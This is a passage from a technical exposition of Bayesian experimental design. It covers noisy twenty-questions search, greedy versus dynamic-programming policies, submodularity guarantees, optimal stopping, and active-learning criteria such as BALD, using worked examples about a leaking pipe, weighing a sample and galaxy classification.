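Any policy whose sets always have probability u\* is optimal, so many different policies are optimal. One of them is *probabilistic bisection*, which Michael Horstein proposed in 1963 as a way to send messages over a noisy line. It always asks whether the target lies below some threshold. On a symmetric channel, the threshold is the median of the current belief. The engineer first tests the first 500 metres of the pipe. If the result is positive, the median moves to 278 metres, so the engineer tests the first 278 metres next. If that result is negative, the median moves to 401 metres.

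The *dyadic policy* fixes all its questions in advance. The engineer tests the second half of the pipe, then the second and fourth quarters together, then every second eighth, and so on. Each test gives information about one binary digit of the leak's position, written as a fraction of the pipe's length. Earlier tests give information only about earlier digits, so the next digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. When u\* is not 1/2, the policy cuts each interval in the proportion u\* to 1 − u\*.

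The dyadic policy is static but does as well as the best adaptive policy, as the best static design did in the linear-Gaussian model. In the leak search, the answers change the shape of the posterior but leave the probability of every later dyadic set at u\*, so the engineer could run all the tests at once.

Bisection and the dyadic policy remove the same amount of entropy on average, but not in every run. After two pressure tests, bisection has removed 1.32 bits if the second result points to the same side as the first and 0.81 bits if it does not. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 1.06 bits, or twice 0.531. The dyadic policy removes 1.06 bits in every case. In simulations of 50 questions by Jedynak and colleagues, the entropy under bisection varied widely around its average.

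### Squared error separates the tied policies

In *Unequal Error Protection Querying Policies for the Noisy 20 Questions Problem*, Chung, Sadler and colleagues (2016) point out that the dyadic policy's estimation error does not converge to zero as the experimenter asks more questions. The policy asks for each digit only once, so it cannot correct a wrong answer. In the pipe example, each digit has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong first digit moves the estimate by 500 metres. The standard deviation of the leak's position is 289 metres before any test, and even an unlimited number of dyadic tests would reduce it only to 173 metres.

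Meanwhile the entropy falls without limit. The posterior concentrates on a smaller and smaller total length of pipe, but that length is made up of short pieces scattered from one end to the other. The tenth digit yields the same 0.531 bits as the first, although it matters 512 times less for the position. The parity question about the values 0, 1, 10 and 11 in the earlier example had the same defect, since it reduced the entropy but left distant values possible.

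Chung and colleagues prove that, among questions that split the belief in half, the median question gives the largest expected reduction in variance at each step. The reduction depends on the distance between the target's average positions given "yes" and given "no", and a cut at the median maximises that distance. After two tests, the typical error is 163 metres with bisection and 183 metres with the dyadic policy. The proof covers one step at a time, so it does not show that bisection minimises squared error over a whole run.

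The long-run error of exact bisection is hard to analyse. Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero (2013), in *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization*, derive an upper bound on the error of a close variant that chooses its thresholds from a grid, and a lower bound on the error of any policy. When 10% of answers are wrong, the variant's mean squared error eventually shrinks by at least 12% per question, and no policy can sustain a reduction of more than 52% per question.

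A static list can also achieve a low squared error if it repeats the questions about the leading digits. Repeated questions reduce entropy less than new ones do, and testing the first half of the pipe a second time gains only 0.211 bits. With plain repetition, the squared error falls exponentially in the square root of the number of questions. Chung and colleagues use error-correcting codes to construct a list for which it falls exponentially in the number of questions.

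Scattered possibilities are not a problem if each takes the same effort to check. Jedynak and colleagues used the dyadic policy to find a letter T in images of 256 by 256 pixels, after flipping a tenth of the pixels at random. They asked sixteen questions, one for each of the eight binary digits of the letter's column and the eight of its row. The answer to each was the number of lit pixels inside the chosen set minus the number outside it. The program then compared the letter with the image one position at a time, starting with the most probable. Over 500 test images it needed 2,022 comparisons on average out of a possible 65,536, about 15 times fewer than an exhaustive search. The formula H − nC predicted a final entropy of 12.32 bits, and the measured average was 12.3.

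### Two coordinates

Jedynak and colleagues' theorem also holds for a target with several coordinates, but minimising the joint entropy then has the same weakness as maximising the EIG for the two-pixel image. The entropy can become arbitrarily low while the experimenter learns about only one coordinate.

For two coordinates, Jedynak and colleagues therefore replace the joint entropy with the larger of the two coordinates' entropies. They assume that the coordinates are independent under the prior and that each question concerns only one of them. If questions about the two coordinates have capacities C₁ and C₂, their policy picks the first coordinate with probability C₂/(C₁ + C₂) and the second otherwise, then asks the next dyadic question about the chosen coordinate. In the long run this reduces each entropy by C₁C₂/(C₁ + C₂) bits per question, and no policy can reduce the larger one faster.

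Suppose answers about east–west position are wrong 10% of the time and answers about north–south position 20% of the time. The capacities are 0.531 and 0.278 bits, respectively. A policy that minimised the joint entropy would ask only about east–west position. The modified policy asks about north–south position about two-thirds of the time, and the entropy of each coordinate falls by an average of 0.18 bits per question.

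### Discrete targets

Jedynak and colleagues warn that their arguments do not extend easily to a discrete target. The experimenter may be unable to find a set with probability u\*. For example, the doctor can only ask whether the patient has the condition, so u is fixed at the doctor's current belief. The entropy of a discrete target also cannot go below zero, so the gains must eventually shrink toward zero.

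A related problem is to find a discrete target with the fewest yes-or-no questions on average when the answers are always correct. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2017) describes how Huffman's method for compressing data gives an optimal set of questions. The method repeatedly merges the two least likely possibilities to build a tree, which gives the questions in order from the top. The average number of questions is at least the entropy H and less than H + 1. It equals H exactly when every probability is a power of ½, because each question can then split the remaining probability evenly. If one of two possibilities has probability 0.9, the entropy is only 0.469 bits, but finding the target still takes one question.

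### Restricted questions and preferences

The greedy policy remains optimal when only some questions are allowed, if the experimenter can always choose one whose yes region has probability u\* under the current belief. Probabilistic bisection meets this condition although it uses only thresholds, because when the belief is continuous, moving the threshold can give the yes region any probability from 0 to 1.

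When the target is discrete, asking only threshold questions can take more questions than necessary. Dagan and colleagues consider three ordered values, 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1%, 98% and 1%. Comparisons such as "is it less than 2?" take 1.99 questions on average, while starting with "is it 2?" takes 1.02. They prove that comparisons and equality questions together can always find the target in at most H + 1 questions on average. Comparisons alone can need close to H + 2.

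Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, extend the theorem to learning a person's preferences from their choices. Each option has a list of numerical features, and the target is the list of weights that the person gives to those features. The person prefers the option with the highest weighted total but reports this preference through a noisy channel. Offering m options divides the possible weights into m regions, one for each preferred option. The expected gain again depends only on the probabilities of these regions, so the greedy rule is optimal whenever the experimenter can find options that produce the best probabilities.

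If the noise treats all options alike, the best question is one where the person is equally likely to prefer each option. Suppose the person picks an option at random a fifth of the time and otherwise reports their true preference. The best question then provides 0.531 bits with two options and 0.885 bits with three.

Pallone and colleagues prove that suitable options always exist for this kind of noise if the experimenter can design options freely, but they may not exist for other kinds. A choice between two options divides the weights by a plane through the origin, and every such plane halves a belief that is symmetric about the origin. A channel that needs a two-thirds to one-third split would then never reach its capacity. The entropy can still fall by a steady amount per question, and the shortfall from capacity grows with the square of the distance from the best split.

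Real choices usually come from a finite catalogue. Pallone and colleagues simulated users choosing among 13,108 physics papers, with 15 randomly drawn papers available for each question. They compared the greedy entropy rule with a rule that minimises the chance of mispredicting which of two papers the user would prefer. Each rule did better on its own measure, but the differences were small. The entropy rule required evaluating 105 pairs of papers per question, while the other rule required estimating 11,025 quantities.

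### Noise that depends on the question

The theorem also requires every question to have the same error rates. Zhou and Hero's *Resolution Limits for the Noisy Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Problem* (2019) considers sensor networks in which the noise in an answer grows with the size of the region asked about. In one of its models, the probability of a wrong answer is proportional to the region's size.

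Suppose the pressure test's error rate is proportional to the length of pipe it covers, at 40% for the whole pipe and 20% for half. The best first test covers about a quarter of the pipe and gains 0.41 bits. Once the engineer has narrowed the leak to a 10-metre stretch, a test of 5 metres is almost always right and gains 0.98 bits. The best one-step gain now depends on the belief, so the proof of greedy optimality fails. Static and adaptive policies also no longer tie, because every dyadic question covers half the pipe and gains only 0.28 bits.

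The noise can also increase as the search narrows. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues model a human expert whose answers become nearly random when the questions are about very small differences in position. They pair the expert with a machine whose error rate is constant, and find that the expert is most useful early in the search.

If the experimenter does not know the error rates, the answers provide information about both the error rates and the target. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues show that the expected reduction in entropy then varies over time, and that bisection is no longer optimal even on a line.

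### Several respondents

The theorem extends to several respondents who make independent errors at known rates. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues prove that the respondents' capacities add. One respondent who is wrong 10% of the time and another who is wrong 20% of the time together provide 0.809 bits per round. Asking them one after the other, using the first answer to choose the second question, gives the same expected entropy as asking both at once.

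The simultaneous questions have to be different but overlapping. For a target between 0 and 1, the experimenter can ask one respondent whether it lies between 1/8 and 5/8 and the other whether it lies between 3/8 and 7/8, which makes the four possible pairs of truthful answers equally likely. If each respondent is wrong 10% of the time, these two questions gain 1.062 bits, compared with 0.742 for asking both respondents the same median question. If each respondent charges a fixed price and the experimenter can ask only one at a time, the best choice is the respondent with the highest capacity minus the weighted price.

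### Counting several objects

*Probabilistic Group Testing under Sum Observations* (Han, Rajan and colleagues, 2018) studies searches for several objects at once. The experimenter asks how many of the objects are in a chosen set and always gets the correct number. A network operator, for example, might use such counts to find which addresses are generating excessive traffic.

For k objects, the answer is a number from 0 to k, so a question can gain at most log₂(k + 1) bits. Under the dyadic policy, each object has an even chance of being in the set, independently of the others and of the earlier answers. The gain per question is therefore the entropy of the number of heads in k fair coin tosses. Han and colleagues prove that no static policy can do better and that this gain is at least half of log₂(k + 1), so the dyadic policy gains at least half as much as the best adaptive policy.

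The greedy policy is at least as good as the dyadic one and sometimes better. With two objects, a dyadic question always gains 1.5 bits. If each of the first two dyadic questions has found one object inside the set and one outside, a third question can make the counts 0, 1 and 2 equally likely and gain 1.585 bits. If the first two counts were 0 and 2, the third question could gain no more than 1.5 bits. Because the best one-step gain depends on the history, the proof for a single target does not apply. Han and colleagues guarantee only that the greedy policy is also within a factor of two of the best.

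For 16 objects, removing 20 bits of entropy per object takes 320 questions if the experimenter locates the objects one at a time. The dyadic policy takes 106, and no policy can do it in fewer than 80.

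## Greedy choice and planning ahead in general problems

In the noisy yes-or-no search, the greedy rule was optimal because the best question reduced entropy by the same expected amount whatever the current belief. In most problems, the value of later experiments depends on earlier choices, so an experimenter who wants the Bayes-optimal policy has to plan the whole run.

### The Bellman equation

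Let U(p) be the uncertainty of a belief p, and let Vₙ(p) be the lowest expected posterior uncertainty that any policy can reach from p with n experiments left. With none left, V₀(p) = U(p). Otherwise

$$V_n(p) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\Big[ V_{n-1}\big(p_{\xi, y}\big) \Big],$$

where p with subscripts ξ and y is the posterior after design ξ gives outcome y. This is the Bellman equation from the noisy-search proof, now for any experiment and any measure of uncertainty, and the experimenter solves it backwards. They find the best last experiment for every belief, use those results to find the best second-to-last experiment, and so on back to the prior.

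The recursion can use the belief instead of the full history because the belief determines both the probabilities of future outcomes and the final uncertainty. In some problems, the recursion must also track physical variables. For example, a drone that measures air pollution can fly only so far between readings, so its position limits the choice of the next design. Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, call the belief and such variables the belief state and the physical state.

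Static and greedy designs are restricted solutions of the same problem as the Bellman solution, so neither can leave less expected uncertainty. The greedy rule replaces Vₙ₋₁ with U in the Bellman equation.

The equation can rarely be solved exactly. In the earlier example of ten yes-or-no questions with 20 to choose from each time, the calculation branches 40 ways at every step, giving about 10¹⁶ branches. Merging branches that contain the same answers in a different order still leaves about 8 billion possible final beliefs. The experimenter could instead tabulate Vₙ on a grid of beliefs. If the target has four possible values and probabilities go up in steps of 1%, the table has 176,851 entries. With 20 possible values, it has about 5 × 10²¹. For a continuous target, the belief is a whole function, so any finite table is an approximation. Some recent methods train neural networks to approximate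 the solution.

### Three ways to weigh a sample

A small Gaussian example shows what the greedy rule can miss. A chemist wants to know the weight of a sample, which has a prior variance of 1. The laboratory has a sensitive scale with an unknown offset, whose prior variance is 10, and a crude scale with no offset. The chemist can take three kinds of reading:

- **A:** the sample on the sensitive scale, which gives the weight plus the offset, with noise variance 1
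- **B:** the sensitive scale when empty, which gives the offset alone, with noise variance 1
- **C:** the sample on the crude scale, which gives the weight, with noise variance 5

The weight and offset are independent under the prior, and the chemist wants the lowest final variance for the weight. The model is linear-Gaussian, so inverse variances add. One reading from C leaves a variance of 1/(1 + 1/5) = 0.833. One reading from A leaves 1/(1 + 1/11) = 0.917, because the unknown offset acts as extra noise and raises the total noise variance to 11. One reading from B gives no information about the weight.

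| First reading | Variance after one reading | Best second reading | Variance after two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.917 | B | 0.656 |
| B | 1 | A | 0.656 |
| C | 0.833 | C | 0.714 |

The greedy rule takes C twice and ends with a variance of 0.714. Reading the empty scale first reduces the variance of the offset from 10 to 0.909, so the noise variance of reading A falls from 11 to 1.909. Taking A second gives a final variance of 1/(1 + 1/1.909) = 0.656.

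C is the best choice with one reading left but the worst first choice with two left. Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2018) note in *Myopic Bayesian Design of Experiments via Posterior Sampling and Probabilistic Programming* that the globally optimal policy may depend on the number of experiments, while the greedy one does not. The greedy policy is therefore convenient when that number is unknown. They consider looking k steps ahead impractical for large k because it means searching over combinations of k designs.

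The greedy rule chooses C every time. Each reading from C adds 0.2 to the inverse variance, while a reading from A would add only 0.09 as long as the offset is unknown, and one from B would add nothing. After ten readings the greedy rule gives a variance of 0.333, compared with 0.284 for five readings each from A and B. In the long run its variance is 25% higher than that of an equal split between A and B.

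### Complementary measurements

Readings A and B are *complementary*, meaning that each makes the other more informative. Alone, A provides 0.063 bits of information about the weight and B provides none, but together they provide 0.304 bits. The greedy rule scores each reading separately, so it does not account for the value of the pair.

Whether two measurements are complementary depends on the experimenter's belief as well as on the instruments. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2018) gives an example with the same structure as A and B. If the experimenter believed the two unknowns were always equal, both readings would measure the same quantity, and taking one would make the other less useful.

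Limits on which experiments are available can have a similar effect. A robot that can search only nearby rooms may have to cross one that is almost certainly empty to reach one that probably holds the object. Loxley and Cheung (2021), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements*, point out that the greedy rule does not allow a modest gain now for the sake of a larger one later. In their simulated search, where each measurement covered only a local area, planning ahead cut the number of measurements by about half.

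### Diminishing returns and the 63% guarantee

The greedy rule is much safer when the target is the whole parameter vector, including every nuisance parameter, and the outcomes are independent given that vector. Let G(S) be the expected information gain from a set S of measurements. The outcome-entropy form of the EIG gives the extra gain from one more measurement e:

$$G(S \cup \{e\}) - G(S) = H(y_e \mid y_S) - H(y_e \mid \theta).$$

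Here H(a | b) is the entropy of a once b is known, averaged over b. The last term does not depend on S, because earlier outcomes do not help predict y_e once θ is known. The term before it cannot rise as S grows, because extra data never increase entropy on average. The gain from adding a measurement therefore stays the same or shrinks as S grows. This property is called *submodularity*, and it rules out complementary measurements.

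If the chemist's target is the weight alone, the argument fails, because A and B share the offset and so are not independent given the weight. If the target is the weight and offset together, the greedy rule picks A, which gives 1.79 bits, and then B, which adds 0.71. This is also the best pair for the weight. Widening the target doesn't help in general, because measurements of nuisance parameters then also count as informative, even when those parameters have little effect on the quantity of interest. Huan and colleagues add that correlated noise can destroy submodularity, and that the reduction in total variance is not submodular in general.

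Submodularity gives a guarantee for greedy selection, which George Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978. Let G\* be the gain from the best set of k measurements. Adding all k of them to the greedy set would bring its gain to at least G\*. By diminishing returns, this would add at most k times what the best single measurement adds. The best single measurement therefore closes at least 1/k of the gap to G\*. After k greedy choices the remaining gap is at most

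$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)^{k} G^* \;\le\; \frac{G^*}{e},$$

so the greedy set gains at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible amount. For two measurements the guarantee is 75%. If the greedy rule may take twice as many measurements as the best set, the same argument guarantees 86%. Huan and colleagues note that no other polynomial-time algorithm can improve on 63% for submodular functions in general.

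If every measurement keeps at least half of its stand-alone gain however many others the experimenter takes, the guarantee rises to 79%. For criteria that are not submodular, the guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ), where the *submodularity ratio* γ is the lowest ratio, over all sets, of the sum of the separate gains to the joint gain. For the chemist who cares only about the weight, γ is at most 0.063/0.304 = 0.21, so the guarantee is at most 19%. The greedy choice achieves 80% of the best gain there, so the bound can be very pessimistic.

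A greedy set can achieve a guaranteed fraction of the best possible information gain and still leave much more uncertainty than the best set. If the best set removes 9.9 of 10 bits of uncertainty, it leaves 0.1 bits, while a greedy set that gains about 63% as much leaves about 3.7 bits.

### Policies that adapt to outcomes

The guarantee above compares one fixed set with another. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system for choosing which question to ask which user, extends it to a greedy rule that adapts to the answers. Under conditional independence, this rule gains at least 63% as much as the best fixed set of the same size. The guarantee does not cover comparison with the best adaptive policy, which can do better than any fixed set.

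Suppose a document is equally likely to be in any of eight lockers and carries one of 1,024 equally likely codes. The experimenter wants to identify both the locker and the code, so the prior entropy is 3 + 10 = 13 bits. The experimenter has four moves, and can use each to open a locker, which shows the code if the document is there, or to ask a clerk for one of the three binary digits of the correct locker's number.

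Suppose a document containing 10 bits of information is equally likely to be in any of eight lockers, and we have four moves. Each move either opens a locker or asks a clerk for one binary digit of the right locker's number. Opening a locker first gains 1.79 bits on average and asking the clerk gains 1 bit, so the greedy rule opens a locker. It keeps opening lockers for the same reason, and finds the document half the time. Otherwise 12 of the original 13 bits of uncertainty remain, so its average gain is 7 bits. No fixed list of four moves gains more than that. But asking for all three digits and then opening the locker they identify gains all 13 bits, so the greedy rule achieves 54% of what the best policy does. A rule that looked two moves ahead would start with the clerk.

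*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives a condition that limits how far greedy choice can fall short of the best adaptive policy. A problem is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of an experiment never rises as the history grows, whatever the outcomes. If the expected benefit is also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive policy's benefit.

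Information gain does not meet this condition. In the locker example, opening a locker gains 1.79 bits at first and 10 bits once the clerk has identified the right one. The repeated medical test also fails the condition because the second test gains less than the first on average but more after a positive result.

When answers are free of errors, a measure of progress that does work is the total probability of the possibilities ruled out so far, which Golovin and Krause prove is adaptive submodular. With this measure, the greedy rule asks the clerk first, because learning a digit rules out half of the probability, while opening a locker rules out 23% on average. It always finds the document within four moves. The guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because ruling out 63% of the probability removes little entropy when there are thousands of possibilities.

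Efficient algorithms need some assumption about structure to guarantee good results. Golovin and Krause show that without adaptive submodularity, and under standard assumptions about computational complexity, any efficient algorithm can fall short of the optimum by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of available experiments. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* later disproved one of their positive results, which was that the greedy rule reaches a required level of benefit Q at no more than (1 + ln Q)² times the lowest expected cost. That bound would make the greedy rule optimal whenever Q = 1, but the paper gives an adaptive problem with Q = 1 in which the greedy cost is at least 1.3 times the optimum.

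Other work looks for conditions under which greedy choice remains nearly optimal without adaptive submodularity. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves such a guarantee for information gain under persistent noise, where repeating a test does not correct its errors. The guarantee depends on how well the noisy readings separate the underlying test results. If the separation is too small, the greedy rule can fail to choose informative tests. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) defines an adaptive version of the submodularity ratio. This ratio gives guarantees for problems that are only partly adaptive submodular, and it bounds how far the best adaptive policy can outperform the best static design.

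### Gaussian sources: optimal at once, or eventually

Liang and colleagues obtain exact results for Gaussian sources. Each source gives a weighted sum of unknown quantities plus noise, and the target is one of those quantities. The experimenter takes B readings in each period, and the greedy rule picks the B readings that leave the lowest variance for the target. The results hold for any decision based on the data, because a lower posterior variance is better for every decision in this setting.

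They assume that there are as many sources as unknowns and that the experimenter needs every source to determine the target. The chemist's readings A and B satisfy this assumption, but adding C violates it, because C can determine the weight without the others.

The greedy rule is optimal from the first reading, for any block size, if the posterior variance is an increasing function of a sum of convex terms, one for each source. Each reading of a source then lowers the value of further readings of that source without changing how the others rank against each other. One example of this structure is a signal with an unknown bias, plus a source that measures the bias, which describes A and B. Without the crude scale, the greedy chemist would take A and then B and end at the optimal 0.656, so adding the scale as a third instrument makes the greedy result worse.

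Even when every source is needed, the greedy rule may be briefly suboptimal. In another of their examples, three unknowns have independent standard normal priors, and the target is θ₁. The sources measure θ₁ − θ₂, θ₂ − θ₃ and θ₃, each with noise variance 1. The best allocation of five readings across these sources is four, one and zero, but the best allocation of six is three, two and one. Adding a sixth reading to the best five can't produce the best six, because the first source has already been read four times. The loss is small. After six readings, the greedy rule gives θ₁ a posterior variance of 0.460, compared with an optimum of 0.455.

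Large blocks remove the problem, because the experimenter can choose complementary readings together. Liang and colleagues prove that the greedy rule is optimal from the start when B is large enough. In a normalised version of the problem with K sources, a sufficient size is

$$B \ge 8(R+1)K^{1.5},$$

where R is larger when the prior is more precise or more correlated. For the chemist with only A and B, this requires 70 readings per period, although the greedy rule is already optimal with one.

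For small blocks, the optimal policy becomes greedy after a finite number of periods, for almost every choice of the sources' weights. The noise-free value that each source measures can be treated as a separate unknown, and these unknowns may be strongly correlated under the prior. As readings accumulate, the estimate of each value depends mostly on its own source's readings, and the sources have independent noise. The values therefore become nearly independent under the posterior, and the complementarities between sources fade.

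This does not help when some sources are unnecessary. Suppose the goal is to estimate θ₁, the sources measure ½θ₁, θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₁ − θ₂, each with noise variance 1, and the prior variance of θ₂ is above 3. Liang and colleagues show that the greedy rule uses only the first source, while a patient experimenter eventually uses only the other two. Each greedy reading adds 0.25 to the inverse variance of θ₁, while the patient experimenter's readings eventually add an average of 1.

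### Long runs and unequal costs

Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proves a more general result for long runs. The model need not be Gaussian, but the likelihood must vary smoothly with the parameters, and for any two parameter values, some experiment must be able to distinguish them. Under these conditions, the greedy rule asymptotically makes the determinant of the posterior covariance as small as any other method can. After many outcomes, the posterior is concentrated in a small region where a smooth model is nearly linear, so the problem approaches the D-optimal design of a linear experiment.

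The theorem concerns all the parameters together, so it does not contradict the chemist's example, in which only the weight matters. It also does not cover short runs, where planning is most likely to help.

When experiments differ in cost, such as time, Kujala recommends choosing the one with the highest expected information gain divided by its expected cost. Suppose the leak-hunting engineer can use a pressure test with a 10% error rate, which takes one minute, or one with a 2% error rate, which takes two. The quicker test gains 0.531 bits per minute and the slower one 0.43, so the engineer should use the quicker test. Kujala proves that this rule achieves the highest possible long-run gain per unit of cost when the best rate is the same after every history, as it is here, and the gains and costs do not vary too widely. For smooth models, whose gains shrink over time, he proves a similar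 result that compares the determinant of the covariance at equal total cost.

Questions should be compared by average gain divided by average time, not by the average of gain divided by time. Suppose two questions each yield 1 bit, but the first takes either 1 minute or 9, with equal probability, and the second always takes 3. The average of the ratio favours the first, at 0.56 bits per minute against 0.33. But the first takes 5 minutes on average, so over a long session it yields only 0.2 bits per minute.

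A fixed budget complicates the rule. If a £1 test gains 0.2 bits and a £10 test gains 1.5, the cheaper test has the better ratio of gain to cost, but an experimenter with £10 who buys it can no longer afford the other. Huan and colleagues report that, when gains are submodular, the experimenter can run the greedy rule once with the plain gain and once with the ratio, then keep the better set. This achieves at least half of the 63% guarantee. A slower method, which tries every set of three experiments as a starting point, achieves the full 63%.

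### When to stop

If the experimenter can state the cost c(ξ) of each experiment in the same units as uncertainty, stopping becomes one more option in the Bellman equation:

$$V(p) = \min\Big\{ U(p),\; \min_{\xi}\Big( c(\xi) + \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid \xi)}\big[V(p_{\xi,y})\big] \Big) \Big\}.$$

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove the equivalent rule for maximising information gain minus cost. For any given way of choosing designs, the experimenter should stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the expected value of continuing.

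In one of their tests, the target has a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 3, and each reading is the target multiplied by a design of at most 3, plus noise of variance 1. The table shows the total gain minus cost, in nats:

| Cost per reading | One reading | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

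At a cost of 0.25 per reading the experimenter should stop after two readings, and at 0.5 after one. Stopping when the next reading would gain less than it costs gives the right answer here. This rule is optimal whenever gains cannot rise along any history, because an experiment that is not worth its cost now will never become worth it.

The rule can stop too early when the gain can rise from one step to the next. Suppose each use of the medical test costs the equivalent of 0.25 bits. A single test gains only 0.211 bits, so the rule stops before the first test. The strategy described earlier, which repeats the test only after a positive result, gains 0.307 bits from an average of 1.18 tests. Those tests cost 0.295 bits, slightly less than the gain.

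Two checks sometimes make planning ahead unnecessary when deciding whether to continue. If any experiment's expected gain exceeds its cost, the experimenter should continue, because doing that experiment and then stopping is already better than stopping now. If the target has finitely many values and the cheapest experiment costs more than the remaining entropy, the experimenter should stop, because no sequence of experiments can remove more entropy than remains.

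Many experimenters instead use a fixed threshold to decide when to stop. Loxley and Cheung attribute one such rule to Lindley, who suggested continuing until the experimenter has gained a preassigned amount of information. This suits someone who needs a certain precision regardless of cost. Cheng and Huan show how a threshold can fail when cost matters. In simulated runs of the Gaussian example, their rule was to stop once the information gained minus the cost reached 1.8. One run stopped after a single experiment and missed larger rewards. Another never reached the threshold and continued past the point where its total was highest.

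In some applications, exact planning of when to stop is practical because a few numbers summarise the belief. Cheng and Huan describe a design by Berry and colleagues for dose-finding drug trials. After each stage, the organisers can abandon the drug, continue testing doses or move to a confirmatory trial. Berry and colleagues worked backwards from the end of the trial and reduced the stopping rule to a table, which the organisers can look up using a few summaries of the drug's apparent advantage over the alternative.

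## Active learning: choosing which examples to label

Planning a whole trial in advance is possible when a few numbers summarise the belief. A machine-learning model can have thousands or millions of parameters, so researchers who choose its training data usually rely on the greedy rule. This branch of experimental design, called *active learning*, suits problems where unlabelled examples are plentiful but labelling them takes time or money.

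Galaxy Zoo, in which volunteers describe the shapes of galaxies, is one example. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Galaxy Zoo* that volunteers needed 14 months and about 60 million responses to classify 304,122 galaxies, while new surveys were photographing galaxies at least as fast as volunteers could classify them. A model trained on some of the volunteers' answers can classify the other galaxies, so it matters which galaxies the volunteers see.

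In active learning, the design is the example x to label, and the outcome y is its label. The target θ is usually the model's parameters, and the likelihood p(y | x, θ) is the model's prediction for given parameter values. A program scores every example in the *pool* of unlabelled examples with a formula called the *acquisition function*. Someone labels the highest-scoring example, the model learns from the new label, and the process repeats. In the formulas below, all probabilities are conditional on the labels collected so far.

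### Uncertain predictions and informative labels

The simplest rule, *uncertainty sampling*, chooses the example whose label is hardest to predict. One version uses the entropy of the prediction, averaged over the current belief about the parameters:

$$\text{score}(x) = H\big(p(y \mid x)\big), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big].$$

Suppose a model predicts whether volunteers will see a bar (a straight band of stars) across the centre of a galaxy. Two hypotheses about the model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, are equally likely. Input 1 is an image so blurred that volunteers would be guessing under either hypothesis. Input 2 is clear, but the hypotheses give opposite predictions for it.

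| | Chance of "bar" under θ₁ | Chance of "bar" under θ₂ | Predictive entropy (bits) | Average entropy if θ were known (bits) | Information gained about θ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

Uncertainty sampling gives the two inputs the same score, although a label for input 1 would provide no information about which hypothesis is right. If θ₁ gave input 2 an 80% chance instead of 90%, input 2's predictive entropy would fall to 0.993 bits. Uncertainty sampling would then choose input 1, the blurred image, even though a label for input 2 would provide 0.397 bits of information about the hypotheses on average.

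The last column is the expected information gain in its outcome-entropy form. Predictive entropy gives the same ranking when the noise is the same for every input, which is common in regression but not in classification. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues warn in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) that predictive entropy alone can make a program keep choosing points near the boundary between classes, or in regions where the labels are very noisy.

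### MacKay's criteria and BALD

David MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) brought Lindley's approach to neural networks. It derives three criteria from three possible targets: the parameters, the model's predictions at chosen inputs, and which of two rival models is right. For the parameters, MacKay approximated the network as linear near its fitted values and the belief as Gaussian. The gain from a label is then

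$$\tfrac12 \log_2\Big(1 + \frac{s^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\Big),$$

where s²(x) is the variance of the network's output at x due to uncertainty about the parameters, and σ² is the noise variance. This is the formula for one further measurement in a linear-Gaussian model. With constant noise, it favours the input where the network's output is most uncertain.

Houlsby and colleagues applied the same target to classification and named the score *Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement*, or BALD:

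$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = H\big(p(y \mid x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[H\big(p(y \mid x, \theta)\big)\Big].$$

The score is high when the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible parameter setting gives a confident prediction, so those predictions must differ.

This form takes much less computation than calculating the drop in parameter entropy directly, which would require a separate posterior for every candidate and every possible label, or 100,000 posteriors for 10,000 candidates and ten classes. BALD needs only the current belief. It also works when the target is a whole function, for which the entropy of the belief is not well defined.

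Houlsby and colleagues used a Gaussian process classifier, in which an unknown function f gives a positive label at x with probability Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If the current belief about f(x) is approximately Gaussian with mean μ and variance s², then

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) \approx h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{s^2+C^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(s^2+C^2)}\right), \qquad C^2 = \frac{\pi \ln 2}{2}.$$

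Here h is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no result. If μ is zero, the model gives a 50% chance of a positive label whatever the value of s. The score is zero when s = 0, because the model then has no uncertainty about that probability, and 0.54 bits when s = 2.

The formula also applies to preferences between pairs of items. If a person prefers u to v when f(u) − f(v) plus some noise is positive, each pair acts as a single input to the classifier, and BALD can choose which pair to ask about.

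For neural networks, researchers often approximate the belief about θ with *Monte Carlo dropout*. They switch off random parts of the network for each prediction and treat each resulting network as a sample from the belief. Walmsley and colleagues combined this method with BALD on Galaxy Zoo data. In their simulations, BALD reduced the number of labelled galaxies needed by up to 35–60%, depending on the feature.

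### Information that does not improve predictions

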